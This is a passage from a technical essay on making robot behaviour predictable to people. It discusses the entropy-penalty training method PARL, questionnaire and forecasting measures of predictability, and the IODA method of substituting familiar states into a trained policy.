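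$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right] - k\,\bar h(\pi)$$

The first term is the usual discounted reward, in which $R_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The second term is the entropy rate $\bar h(\pi)$ multiplied by a weight $k$, which the designer chooses. When $k = 0$, only the first term remains, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

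To calculate the entropy rate, the researchers begin with the uncertainty in a single state. Let $P_\pi(x,y)$ be the probability that a robot in state $x$ will be in state $y$ one step later if it follows policy $\pi$. The *local entropy* of $x$ is

$$l_\pi(x) = -\sum_y P_\pi(x,y)\log P_\pi(x,y)$$

and the entropy rate is the long-run average of the local entropy over the states the robot visits. It therefore resembles an average reward per step, which reinforcement learning already knows how to handle.

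One obstacle remains. Reinforcement-learning algorithms need a score for each action in each state, but the local entropy depends on the whole mixture of actions that the policy might take. PARL therefore uses a substitute, or *surrogate*, that depends only on the state $x$ and the action $a$:

$$\tilde l(x,a) = -\sum_y P(y\mid x,a)\log P(y\mid x,a)$$

The surrogate measures the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If a robot at a fork tosses a coin to choose between left and right, then always ends up where it steers, its local entropy at the fork is 0.693 nats, but the surrogate is zero for both actions.

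The surrogate is still enough to find a policy with the lowest possible entropy rate. Choosing at random among actions can add uncertainty about the next state but cannot remove any, so the long-run average of the surrogate, $\tilde h(\pi)$, is never higher than the true entropy rate $\bar h(\pi)$. For a deterministic policy, the two are equal because there is no random choice of action. Now let $\hat\pi$ be a deterministic policy with the lowest surrogate average of any policy. For every other policy $\pi$,

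$$\bar h(\hat\pi) = \tilde h(\hat\pi) \le \tilde h(\pi) \le \bar h(\pi)$$

Therefore, no policy can have a lower true entropy rate than $\hat\pi$. A standard theorem guarantees that such a deterministic policy exists under some technical conditions on how the robot moves between states.

The argument does not extend to policies that choose at random. The coin-tossing robot already has the lowest possible surrogate, so the penalty gives it no incentive to stop tossing. Jarne Ornia and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the penalty does not directly discourage the robot from exploring during training. But someone standing at the fork still cannot predict which way the robot will go, so the designers would have to remove the coin toss in some other way.

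### How the training works

In practice, the robot doesn't know the probabilities in these formulas, so it has to learn them along with the policy. In each round of training, the robot runs its current policy and records what happens. A neural network then learns from these records to predict the average next state for each state and action. The size of the network's errors is used to estimate the surrogate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the entropy is the logarithm of the average squared error times a scaling factor, plus a constant.

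The algorithm also learns two *value functions*, which estimate the long-run consequences of being in a state. One covers reward, and the other covers how far future entropy will exceed its average. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that increases reward minus $k$ times entropy:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\left(\nabla_\theta J - k\,\nabla_\theta \tilde h\right)$$

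Here $J$ is the expected discounted reward, $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment, and each $\nabla_\theta$ is the rate at which a quantity changes as the parameters change. The next round starts from the adjusted policy. Under the paper's assumptions, this process converges to a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might be better.

The prediction network does not have to be perfect. If it misplaces at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability for every state and action, the error in the surrogate is at most $\epsilon\log N - \epsilon\log\epsilon$, where $N$ is the number of states. With 1,000 states and an $\epsilon$ of 1%, the bound is about 0.12 nats.

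### Choosing the weight

The effect of $k$ is easiest to see when the task reward is also an average per step, a version that the researchers describe as well. Suppose a robot has two actions. The first earns 1.0 per step and leads to either of two outcomes with even odds, an entropy of 0.693 nats. The second earns 0.9 and leads to one outcome 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, an entropy of 0.199 nats. The scores are

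$$1.0 - 0.693k \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 - 0.199k$$

The first action scores 0.93 and the second 0.88 when $k = 0.1$, but they score 0.65 and 0.80 when $k = 0.5$. The scores are equal at $k = 0.1/0.494$, or about 0.20, and above that the second action scores higher.

Like the condition for the two routes, this divides a loss of reward by a gain in predictability. The weight $k$ takes the place of $v$, the value of a correct forecast. But $v$ comes from the user's task, while the designer has to pick $k$ without knowing that task.

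In the average-reward version, the algorithm can also apply the penalty to each outcome as it happens, by adding $k\log P(y\mid x,a)$ to the reward. With $k = 0.2$, an outcome that had a 95% chance lowers the reward by about 0.01, and one that had a 5% chance lowers it by about 0.60. On average this equals the entropy penalty, and the algorithm needs one value function instead of two.

### What the penalty did in simulation

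Two small navigation tasks show the difference most clearly. In one, a robot could switch off the moving obstacles in its way, but doing so reduced its reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 0.95. Robots trained with PARL consistently switched them off. In the other, the direct route crossed slippery ground, where the robot had a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction. PARL robots went around the slippery ground, while robots trained with ordinary PPO crossed it.

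Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested PARL on three walking bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on two simulated driving tasks. The table compares ordinary PPO with PARL at two weights. Each cell gives the average total reward, followed by the entropy rate. Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities such as joint angles, so only the differences between entropy rates matter.

| Task | PPO | PARL, $k = 0.1$ | PARL, $k = 0.5$ |
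|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,466 / 1.19 | 2,047 / 0.06 | 1,073 / −1.90 |
| Ant | 2,459 / 0.80 | 2,107 / −0.04 | 1,204 / −5.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,151 / 1.01 | 4,482 / 0.31 | 3,963 / −0.54 |
| Highway driving | 18.88 / −0.88 | 21.05 / −1.43 | 21.03 / −1.51 |
| Roundabout driving | 29.26 / −0.23 | 28.86 / −0.28 | 17.99 / −2.13 |

The researchers estimated these entropy rates from the logarithm of the squared prediction error, so a drop of 1.39 means that the typical error halved. For the two-legged Walker, the stronger weight cut the typical error nearly fivefold but also cut the reward by more than half. The four-legged Ant also lost about half its reward, even though its runs lasted longer. It kept to a very small range of positions, which suggests it became predictable largely by moving less. HalfCheetah, a two-legged running body, received 8% more reward with the weaker weight than with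 PPO. The researchers suggest that ordinary training can produce needlessly complicated movements, but rewards varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of about 1,650) that the gain could be due to chance.

Removing the randomness from the PPO Walker's choice of actions lowered its entropy rate less than PARL's stronger penalty did. Taking the average action every time reduced the rate from 1.19 to 0.74, while PARL with $k = 0.5$ reached −1.90.

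The MuJoCo simulator is deterministic. An earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics* (2023), notes that a deterministic policy in a deterministic world has a true entropy rate of zero, however complicated its movements. The MuJoCo figures in the table instead come from the errors of the learned prediction network. In these tasks, PARL therefore favoured movements that a neural network could predict accurately, and a person might find different movements easy to predict.

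On the highway, the cars trained with PARL stopped overtaking, and their average speed fell from 5.62 to 5.11 with $k = 0.1$ and to 5.06 with $k = 0.5$. They received less reward per time step, because the reward favoured speed, but their runs lasted longer, so they received more in total. Most drivers would probably find a car that keeps its speed down and stays in its lane easier to anticipate.

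On the roundabout, the penalty had the opposite effect on speed. With $k = 0.1$, little changed. With $k = 0.5$, the cars drove through at a steady high speed, 3.75 instead of 2.80, because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty and leaving quickly reduced that uncertainty. Total reward fell by 39% with $k = 0.5$ and by 42% with $k = 1$. Shorter runs account for only part of the loss, since reward per time step also fell.

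The roundabout result points to a risk for robots that work near people. The penalty covers all uncertainty about the next state, including uncertainty caused by others. If the state includes a person's movements, a robot could lower its entropy rate by hurrying past or avoiding that person, much as the navigating robot switched off its obstacles. Sally's unpredictable wrist turns would also count against the arm, although they are the reason she is using it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not claim that the penalty is desirable in every application.

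### Related penalties

Eysenbach and colleagues introduced robust predictable control in 2021. According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, it limits the number of bits of information a policy may use, which leads to simpler policies. In a comparison on the Ant, a version of PARL based on soft actor-critic earned a reward of 6,173 with an entropy rate of −0.70. Robust predictable control earned 5,640 with an entropy rate of 1.92 when it allowed five bits, and 2,084 with a rate of 1.81 when it allowed two. On Hopper, a one-legged body, the two-bit version earned 2,667, slightly more than the better of the two PARL versions. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the comparison qualitative because robust predictable control does not try to lower the entropy rate.

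The same tests included a method whose policies are always deterministic, meaning it never chooses an action at random. On the Ant, it still had the highest entropy rate, at 4.14, so its movements were the hardest for the network to predict.

Surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, by Berseth and colleagues, keeps a running estimate of how often the robot visits each state and penalises it for visiting rare ones. This measure of predictability can differ from the entropy rate. A robot that steadily alternates between two places spends half its time in each, so its location at a random moment is as uncertain as it can be, but anyone who sees where it is now knows where it will go next. The method also measures surprise relative to the robot's own history, not the user's.

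### Low entropy does not mean that people will expect it

No people took part in the PARL experiments, and none of these penalties refers to what an observer expects. To see what that leaves out, let $p$ be the robot's probabilities for what will happen next and $q$ the probabilities that a person gives to the same outcomes. The person's average surprise, measured by how improbable they thought each outcome was, is

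$$-\sum_i p_i\log q_i = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term on the right is the robot's own entropy. The second, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the person's expectations are from the robot's actual behaviour and is zero only when the two match. An entropy penalty reduces the first term but does not account for the second.

Suppose a robot turns left 95% of the time, but a visitor is 95% sure it will turn right. The robot's entropy is only 0.20 nats, but the visitor's average surprise is 2.85 nats. If the robot instead turns each way half the time and the visitor expects this, entropy and average surprise are both 0.69 nats, so entropy is higher than before but surprise is lower. The cup-carrying arm that always stopped during a spill resembles the left-turning robot because it was consistent but hard for a newcomer to foresee.

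Low entropy has a lasting benefit. As a person watches the robot and learns its habits, $q$ moves closer to $p$ and the divergence shrinks towards zero. The remaining surprise is $H(p)$, which even a perfectly informed observer cannot avoid. PARL lowers this minimum, so it should help most when the robot's habits are simple enough to learn and people have time to learn them. It should help much less on a first attempt at a new task.

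Penalising only the mismatch would not work either. *IncentRL* (2026), which studies a penalty for outcomes that differ from a preferred distribution, rearranges the same equation:

$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = H(p) + \sum_i p_i\log q_i$$

A robot trained to minimise the divergence is therefore rewarded for higher entropy, other things being equal. If Sally had no idea which side of a vase the arm would pass, $q$ would be one half for each side, and the arm would minimise the divergence by choosing at random. Her average surprise on that first occasion would be 0.69 nats whatever the arm did, but she could learn to anticipate an arm that always passed on the left. A designer with a good estimate of $q$ would do better to penalise the person's total surprise, which includes both the entropy and the divergence, and to update the estimate as the person learns.

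## How is predictability measured?

Researchers can calculate a robot's entropy from its movements alone, but they have to involve a person to find out what that person expects. They can ask the person to predict what the robot will do and check the prediction, ask the person to rate the robot's predictability, or measure how well the two work together. These four kinds of measure can give conflicting results for the same robot.

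### Forecasting tests

A forecasting test comes closest to the definition of predictability. The researcher shows a person part of a rollout, asks what the robot will do next, and compares the answer with what it does. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched the first 20 steps of an agent's movements and predicted its next five actions. The agent was another person in one study and a short program in another.

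Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested whether people could apply what they had learned to new situations. Participants watched a simulated taxi robot deliver packages on a small grid, where it gained reward for passing through recharging stations and lost reward for crossing mud. They then predicted the robot's route on a new layout. Mud appeared as yellow squares and recharging stations as green hexagons, so participants could not rely on their own opinions about mud. This disguise helps researchers find out what people learn from watching a policy, but it would be a mistake in a study of Sally's first attempt at watering, because she anticipates the arm partly from her ideas about cups and water.

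A high share of correct answers can mean very little. If an arm carries straight on at 90 steps out of 100, someone who always answers "straight on" is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the policy. One remedy is to compare the share of correct answers, $a$, with the share that a constant guess would get, $b$:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

A person who is right 95% of the time then has a skill of 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. Another remedy is to ask only when the robot could plausibly do several things, such as just after Sally turns the wrist.

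Counting correct and incorrect forecasts also leaves out how sure people were. If people state how likely each forecast is to be correct, researchers can subtract the share of correct forecasts from the average confidence. Someone who is 90% sure on average but right 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Confidence matters under partitioned control because it determines whether the user starts pouring or waits to see what the arm does.

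The main drawback is that the test changes the situation. People who know a question is coming watch the robot more closely than usual, and pausing to ask it interrupts what they were doing.

### Statistics of the robot's behaviour

Predictability can be measured statistically, without human participants. The researcher records the robot's states and actions over many rollouts and calculates how regular they are, for instance with the entropy rate. A simulator can produce thousands of rollouts overnight, enough to include events too rare to appear in a study with 20 people.

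Like the entropy penalty, these statistics leave out the observer. Suppose two robots carry cups across a kitchen and can pass a table on either side. Robot A always takes the long way round, for no visible reason. Robot B takes the short way 80% of the time and the long way otherwise. Before seeing either robot move, 90% of people expect the short way. After watching many runs, everyone predicts the route that each robot takes most often.

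| | Entropy of the route | Correct forecasts, first-time observers | Correct forecasts, experienced observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0 nats | 10% | 100% |
| Robot B | 0.50 nats | 74% | 80% |

Robot A would surprise almost everyone in a hospital corridor full of first-time visitors, but a researcher who reported only the entropy would recommend it for that setting.

Pagliarani and colleagues propose a log-probability score that includes an observer, but it is averaged over time steps, which can hide a brief surprise. If each step in a 1,000-step rollout has a log-probability of −0.1, except for one violent lunge at −10, the lunge moves the average only from −0.10 to −0.11. They therefore want evaluations to report rare and extreme behaviour as well, since one unexplained lunge may matter more than many ordinary trials. They also want researchers to check such scores against how accurately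 people anticipate the robot, how surprised they are and how often they step in.

### Ratings from a single question

Robot studies often just ask people how predictable the robot was. This takes seconds and captures whether people feel at ease planning around the robot, which a forecasting test can miss. In the watering study, Sheidlower and colleagues asked people one question about how far the arm's behaviour matched their expectations and had them rate one statement about being surprised, both on five-point scales. In *Visual Proactivity* (2026), people walked to marked goals in a space they shared with a moving robot and rated its predictability after every four trials. A single rating cannot show whether the robot was a little odd throughout or did one very strange thing.

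The wording of a questionnaire can make its answers hard to interpret. *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) gave participants seven options for rating how well they could predict the robot, but labelled 5 "Well" and 6 "Slightly Well", so anyone who followed the labels gave a higher number for a weaker rating. In a trust questionnaire from *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), predictability is one statement among many, and each answer stands for both a level of agreement and a share of the time. "Neutral" also means 41–60% of the time, so a participant with no opinion would choose the same answer as one who is certain that the robot is predictable half the time.

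After watching an outcome on video, participants in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) rated whether they had received enough information to predict it. They could still replay the video while answering. Outcomes tend to look more foreseeable once people know them, so such a rating is a poor substitute for a forecast made beforehand.

It also matters which question researchers ask. Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, put three separate questions to 26 people. Each person watched a robot learn to reach a goal on a grid, and chose a preference such as passing obstacles clockwise. In some versions, a control mechanism called a shield replaced the robot's chosen action with the preferred one, provided that this was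 safe and that the robot valued it at least as highly. In some versions, the robot also explained its choices. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale

- how far they understood why the robot moved as it did ("legibility");
- how far they understood what it would do next ("predictability");
- how far it behaved as they had expected ("expectability").

The legibility question is broader than the 2013 definition, which covers only the robot's goal. A robot that both followed preferences and gave explanations was rated higher on legibility, predictability and expectability than one that did neither. A robot that only followed preferences was rated more legible than one that only gave explanations, but their predictability ratings did not differ significantly. Adding explanations to a robot that already followed preferences raised only its expectability rating.

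A single question about whether the robot was "transparent" would have hidden these differences. Combining the answers afterwards can also hide them. The same study calculated one transparency score, with weights of 0.385 for legibility, 0.352 for predictability and 0.299 for expectability. The weights add up to 1.036, so a robot rated 7 out of 7 on every question would score 7.25. More importantly, two robots can get the same total for different reasons, and a user who needs to know what the robot will do next cares mainly about one of the three qualities.

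### Longer questionnaires

Researchers who ask only one question about predictability cannot tell how much of the answer reflects predictability and how much reflects the question's wording. Asking several questions lets them check whether the answers rise and fall together. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) make this case against single questions in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*. They present TOROS, a 26-item scale they developed with 1,223 participants, in which nine items concern predictability.

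One of their experiments suggests that adding questionnaire items does not make clear what people are rating. It used pictures of a robot heading for its charging station, which varied in how well the robot explained itself, how clear its intention was and how predictably it behaved. The 322 participants gave higher predictability scores when the robot behaved more predictably, but explanations had a larger effect on those scores. Partial eta squared, the share of variation in the scores that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors, was 0.07 for predictable behaviour and 0.12 for explanations.

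The explanations may have helped people anticipate the robot. But people who feel they understand something may also feel they can predict it, a possibility the researchers raise. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because participants made no forecasts.

The Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) scale is for automated systems in general. Users rate six statements from 1 to 6. Two are about whether they can see what information the system uses, two about whether they understand what it does with that information, and two about whether they can predict the result. The score is the average rating. In *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024) tested the scale with 317 users of Germany's COVID-19 contact-tracing app and 230 users of the music service Spotify. Its internal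 consistency, a measure of how closely the answers move together, with a maximum of 1, was 0.93 and 0.91 in the two groups.

SIPA has two limits as a measure of predictability. Only a third of the score concerns prediction, so someone who can see every input but has no idea what the output will be could still get a middling score. The scale is also sensitive to wording. When the Spotify users answered both the original and a version in plainer language, the two scores correlated at only 0.52. Schrills and colleagues tell researchers to adapt the instructions to each system but leave the statements unchanged. A robotics laboratory that rewrites the statements to be about arms and cups cannot assume it is still using the same scale.

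### The Perceived System Predictability scale

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a scale that measures only the feeling of being able to predict a system. They divide this feeling into three overlapping facets. *Epistemic* predictability concerns whether the user has seen enough of the system. *Aleatory* predictability concerns whether the system is consistent or has some randomness that more observation would not remove. For example, someone can know everything about how a die works and still be unable to predict the next roll. *Effective* predictability is the overall sense of knowing what the system will do, which they treat as more than the sum of the other two.

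Two statements cover each facet. In paraphrase, users rate how far they agree that

- the system behaves predictably, and they can tell which responses are likely (effective);
- they have seen enough responses to predict its behaviour, and its past responses tell them what it will probably do (epistemic);
- they can tell the reasons for its decisions, and its behaviour follows a consistent pattern (aleatory).

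Users rate each of the six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score is the average of the six ratings. Researchers can also average each pair of statements separately. In a worked example by Schuff and colleagues, a user rates the effective statements 4 and 5, the epistemic ones 3 and 3, and the aleatory ones 6 and 5. The overall score is 4.3, and the pairs average 4.5, 3.0 and 5.5. This user finds the system consistent but has not seen enough of it, so more demonstrations should help more than making the system steadier.

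The researchers drew 60 candidate statements from their theory and from interviews with 40 people. Six experts then judged each statement for relevance and clarity, and the researchers used their comments to reduce the list to 40. They next interviewed 20 online workers, who had to rephrase the statements and explain their answers, and cut the list to 16. Some workers who described themselves as neutral had chosen 5 instead of 4 on the scale, so the researchers gave every number a verbal label. They cut the list to 12 after five more interviews, and to six using data from 200 people.

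In the first of two studies, those 200 people saw examples of a made-up system that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B, predicted its answer for three more shapes, and rated the candidate statements. Five versions of the task differed in how many examples people saw and how often the system contradicted itself. These differences accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores ($\eta^2 = 0.25$). The most consistent version scored about two points higher than the most erratic one on the seven-point scale, so the scale responds to large differences in predictability.

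The questionnaire does not clearly distinguish the three facets. Scores for the pairs of statements correlated with one another at 0.88 to 0.90, and Schuff and colleagues conclude that the data support using a single overall score. Doubling the number of examples raised that score by half a point, which was not statistically significant. One of the aleatory statements is also questionable, because being able to tell the reasons for a decision sounds more like understanding than a judgement about randomness. An explanation could raise agreement with that statement even if the system was no easier to predict.

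### Feeling able to predict and predicting correctly

The second study, with another 200 people, compared the feeling with actual predictions. The system was a program that classed restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for their words. It handled negation badly, and classed "Wouldn't recommend" as positive. Participants saw 20 examples, half with wrong answers, and then predicted the program's answers for 20 new sentences. Since the program was also wrong about half of these, someone who judged the sentences for themselves would have predicted its answers correctly about half the time.

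Six groups of 25 people saw the program with no explanation, with a heatmap highlighting important words, or with a bar chart of the same information. Half of these groups could also type in their own sentences. Two more groups saw versions with medium or high added random noise and no explanations. Everyone rated the six statements after making their forecasts.

The table shows the estimated effects. The figures for noise are differences from the version without noise, converted from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical models.

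| Change | Feeling of predictability (1–7) | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap instead of bar chart | +0.3 ($p = 0.01$) | No significant effect of explanation format |
| Medium noise | About +0.1, not significant | About −15 percentage points ($p < 0.001$) |
| High noise | About +0.1, not significant | About −17 percentage points ($p < 0.001$) |

Changing the chart therefore changed how predictable the program seemed without making people better at predicting it. The experiment cannot show whether heatmaps made the program seem more predictable or bar charts made it seem less so. The difference also depended on how people used the system. Among those who tried out their own sentences, the model's estimate was slightly lower for heatmaps than for bar charts.

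Noise had the opposite pattern. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because nobody can forecast a random number, but people's sense of predictability should also have fallen, and it did not. They may have had too little evidence of inconsistency, since only a few of the training sentences appeared twice. Schuff and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people have their own opinion of whether a review is positive, and this may give them an illusion of understanding the program. People had no such opinion about coloured shapes, and they did notice inconsistency there.

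Household robot tasks are probably more like the reviews than the shapes, because most people have firm ideas about how to carry a cup. If so, Sally could feel sure how an arm will pour without having seen it pour, and her high rating would reflect her ideas about cups more than her knowledge of the arm.

The feeling of predictability had a simple correlation of only 0.05 with correct forecasts. But Schuff and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for factors such as trust and time spent. In that model, people who found the program more predictable made moderately more correct forecasts ($p = 0.01$), while people who trusted it more made fewer. Trust and the feeling of predictability had a correlation of 0.56, so their opposite effects may have masked each other in the raw figures. SIPA scores had no significant relationship with correct forecasts,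 even though their correlation with the new scale was 0.86.

This is weak evidence that the scale can replace a forecast. The relationship appears only after adjusting for trust, so it gives a designer little help in judging whether the robot will surprise a particular user.

The scale has also not yet been validated on a robot. Both studies used classifiers, which give single, separate answers. A robot moves continuously, so "response" could mean a whole delivery or the next small hand movement. The participants had nothing at stake in their forecasts, whereas a user with a tilted cup finds out within a second whether the forecast was right. That feedback might bring users' feeling of predictability closer to the accuracy of their forecasts. Schuff and colleagues do not claim that their effect sizes will carry over to more complex systems.

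### Team results

Researchers can measure the results that predictability is supposed to achieve instead of asking people about it. In the watering study, Sheidlower and colleagues calculated a "pour error" from how far each of the five pots fell short of its share of beads. Other studies use completion time, collisions, or how often the person steps in. Users care about these results, and measuring them doesn't depend on anyone's ability to describe their own expectations.

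Task performance also depends on things other than predictability, such as the operator's skill at pouring. Some robots are slow even for people who know them well. Sheidlower and colleagues point out that even an expert would need longer with the arm that stops whenever beads are falling, so its completion times are weak evidence of whether people could anticipate the stops.

Interventions are also ambiguous. A person may leave the controls alone because they know what the robot will do or because they trust it too much. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a study in which people carried out irreversible requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it less reliable. Recording only their compliance would have led to the conclusion that they were satisfied with the robot.

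Combining team results with ratings does not necessarily solve the problem. The watering study found a strong correlation between low pour error and ratings that the robot behaved as expected. This is consistent with predictability helping, but participants gave their ratings after seeing how the pour had gone. Someone who saw beads spill onto the table may report that the robot didn't match their expectations because the attempt failed, even if the arm moved as they had expected. The result of the pour could not influence a forecast made beforehand.

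### Choosing measures for a study

| Research question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Can a newcomer tell what the robot will do? | Forecasts before any practice | Ask when the robot has real alternatives |
| Can people learn its habits? | Repeated forecasts in new situations | Prior beliefs can pass for learning |
| Is its behaviour regular enough to learn? | Entropy rate or a similar statistic over many rollouts | Report rare lurches separately |
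| Do people feel able to predict it? | Perceived System Predictability scale | Not yet validated on robots |
| Did it surprise them during this task? | Ratings of surprise and expectation alignment | The outcome may colour the answer |
| Is their confidence justified? | Confidence in each forecast, compared with accuracy | Needs many forecasts per person |
| Does predictability help the team? | Team results, with forecasts made beforehand | Skill and task difficulty also matter |

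When users have partial control of the robot, a sound study starts recording before they touch the controls, because researchers need to know which rollouts each user has seen and how well they can steer. The watering study addressed both by giving everyone up to three minutes of practice and the same three demonstrations. It would also have helped to ask participants how they planned to pour, where they thought the arm would go once the wrist turned, and how sure they were. Their answers would have directly recorded the expectation $W$, which Sheidlower and colleagues had to leave unknown in their formula.

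During the task, the researchers should log the user's commands, the policy's commands and the robot's state on a common clock. They can then measure the distance between the forecast state and the actual one, and distinguish a swerve caused by the policy from one caused by a slip of the joystick. The log should also record pauses, reversals and attempts to correct the robot. Asking questions during a pour would disrupt it, so it is better to question a separate group, or to stop the robot at a few chosen points in extra trials that do not count towards the team's result.

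Afterwards, participants can rate how surprised they were, how well the robot matched their expectations and how predictable it seemed overall, and describe in their own words anything they did not expect. A second set of forecasts would show what they learned from the attempt. If each person tries several versions of the robot, as in the watering study, the order should vary between people, because every run adds to what they have seen. Another test some days later is also worthwhile. Narayan found that people who corrected faulty demonstrations and explained their reasoning remembered a policy better over time, and a test on the day could miss this benefit.

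## Can a trained policy be made predictable without retraining?

Designers can add a penalty like PARL's only while the robot is training, and Sally's arm finished training before she thought of watering her flowers. Sheidlower and colleagues designed Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions (IODA) for this situation. The algorithm changes the state that the policy receives as input without changing the policy itself. When Sally tips the cup, IODA substitutes a state in which the cup is upright, so the arm continues along the flower bed as it would on any delivery.

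### How IODA works

To prepare, the designers store the rollouts the user has seen as a set $D$, then train a detector to recognise states unlike those in $D$. For their first simulation, the researchers used Deep SVDD, a method that trains a neural network to place familiar states close to a central point. A new state that lands too far from that point counts as unfamiliar.

The rest happens at every time step while the robot runs:

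1. The detector examines the real state $s$.
2. If $s$ is familiar, the policy receives it as usual. If not, IODA searches $D$ for the nearest state, $s'$, and the policy receives that one.
3. IODA combines the policy's action with the user's command $u$, and the robot carries out the joint action from where it really is.

For an unfamiliar state, the calculation is

$$s' = \arg\min_{x \in D} d(s,x), \qquad s_{\text{next}} = T\big(s,\; u\circ\pi^*(s')\big)$$

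$T$ takes the real $s$ because imagining the cup upright doesn't change the actual cup. *Modifying RL Policies with Imagined Actions* (Sheidlower, Aronson and Short, 2023) introduced the first version of the algorithm, and its pseudocode keeps the real and imagined states separate. The 2024 pseudocode overwrites $s$ with the imagined state, so anyone who follows it literally would compute the robot's next position from the wrong starting position.

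IODA relies on the closest-case assumption and never checks whether the substitution reduces the user's surprise. The search also has to finish within one time step, and the researchers warn that slow distance calculations could delay the robot.

### Which familiar state is nearest?

The choice of distance measure $d$ can determine whether IODA helps or does harm. In this invented example, a state consists of the cup's position along a one-metre path and the angle of the wrist. Sally has tipped the wrist to 60 degrees at 0.40 m. The stored rollouts contain two candidates, one at the same place with the wrist level and one near the end of the path with the wrist at 5 degrees. Here $d$ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, which the researchers used in both their simulation and their user study.

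| Stored state | Distance with angles in degrees | Distance with angles in radians |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m, 0° | 0 + 60 = 60 | 0 + 1.05 = 1.05 |
| 0.90 m, 5° | 0.50 + 55 = 55.5 | 0.50 + 0.96 = 1.46 |

IODA picks the right place on the path when angles are in radians, but a place half a metre too far along when they are in degrees, because a difference of 5 degrees then outweighs one of 0.50 m.

Suppose the arm normally moves 2 cm per step at 0.40 m and slows to 0.5 cm per step at 0.90 m. After the wrong match, it moves at a quarter of its usual speed and pours four times as much water on the flowers beneath it. Because it has hardly moved, the next search will probably return the same wrong match. The result could be worse if the policy output target positions instead of small displacements, because the arm would then try to jump half a metre.

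More generally, if each degree of wrist difference counts as much as $w$ metres, the right state is chosen when $60w < 0.5 + 55w$, which simplifies to $w < 0.1$. Measuring the wrist angle in degrees makes $w$ equal to 1, and measuring it in radians makes $w$ about 0.017.

A standard remedy for mismatched units is to divide each difference by how much that quantity normally varies. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots for shops, does something similar with the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between quantities. It compares the policy network's representations of states and sets its thresholds for unfamiliarity from distances in the training data.

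That paper uses the distance to flag unfamiliar states, but the same kind of scaling could pick the wrong substitute. Suppose that in ordinary deliveries the cup's position has a standard deviation of 0.30 m and the wrist angle has one of only 2 degrees. Sally's state is then 60/2 = 30 units from the right match and 0.5/0.3 + 55/2, or about 29.2, from the wrong one, so the wrong match is closer. Scaling gives the most weight to whatever normally varies least, which here is the angle of the wrist Sally is turning, so it would make her tilt easy to detect but the matching place on the path harder to find.

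Leaving the wrist out of the search would solve the problem in this example, since the policy no longer controls the wrist. IODA would then compare only positions and find an exact match at 0.40 m. But this fix may not suit other tasks, and a robot that works from camera images has no separate number for the wrist to leave out.

The method in *Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025) also gives an unchanged policy a familiar input in place of an unfamiliar one. If the robot has learned to put pens in a cup and encounters a pencil, the policy receives stored observations of a pen. The search for these observations considers only moments when the arm was in a similar pose, and at most one from each demonstration, which guards against choosing the wrong stage of the movement. An expert then describes in words which objects correspond. Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy tested several ways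 of finding a match, using a real arm.

The policy had learned to sweep paper one way as recycling and sweets the other way as organic waste. With unfamiliar rubbish, matching by general-purpose image features gave a success rate of about 37%, and matching by the policy's own features gave about 33%. Neither method ever put an unfamiliar object in the cup. Crisps don't look like sweets, so the policy needed the expert's descriptions to treat both as organic waste. With those descriptions, success rates on unfamiliar objects were 76 percentage points higher than the unaided policy's in both tasks, with ten rollouts for each object.

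The improvement required frequent help. When the rubbish was crisps, the robot asked an expert for help about five times per rollout, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that novices may find its questions difficult. Unlike IODA, their method uses the robot's training data as its reference set and aims to complete the task. A movement could therefore succeed and still surprise someone who had never seen the demonstrations.

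### The navigation simulation

Sheidlower and colleagues first tried IODA on the simulated robot that had to visit points outside its workspace while a user controlled one axis of its movement. A program played the user and steered as well as possible along that axis. The reward was the negative of the robot's distance from its goal, so the policy learned to head straight there. The researchers recorded 1,000 rollouts of the trained policies and fitted the detector to them.

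The experiment compared IODA with two unaltered policies, one that moved erratically outside the workspace and one that waited to get back inside. Only IODA let the simulated user reach all the points and then continue easily to the final goal. When the robot strays over a side edge, the nearest familiar state is likely to be just inside the edge and level with the robot. From there the policy would keep heading for the goal, so the robot does too.

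The test conditions were favourable because both coordinates were lengths, so differing units could not distort the match. The researchers also acknowledge that distances were well defined and the robot's actions fairly predictable. Because the user was simulated, the result shows that the familiar movement was useful but not whether a person would find it unsurprising.

### The flower-watering study

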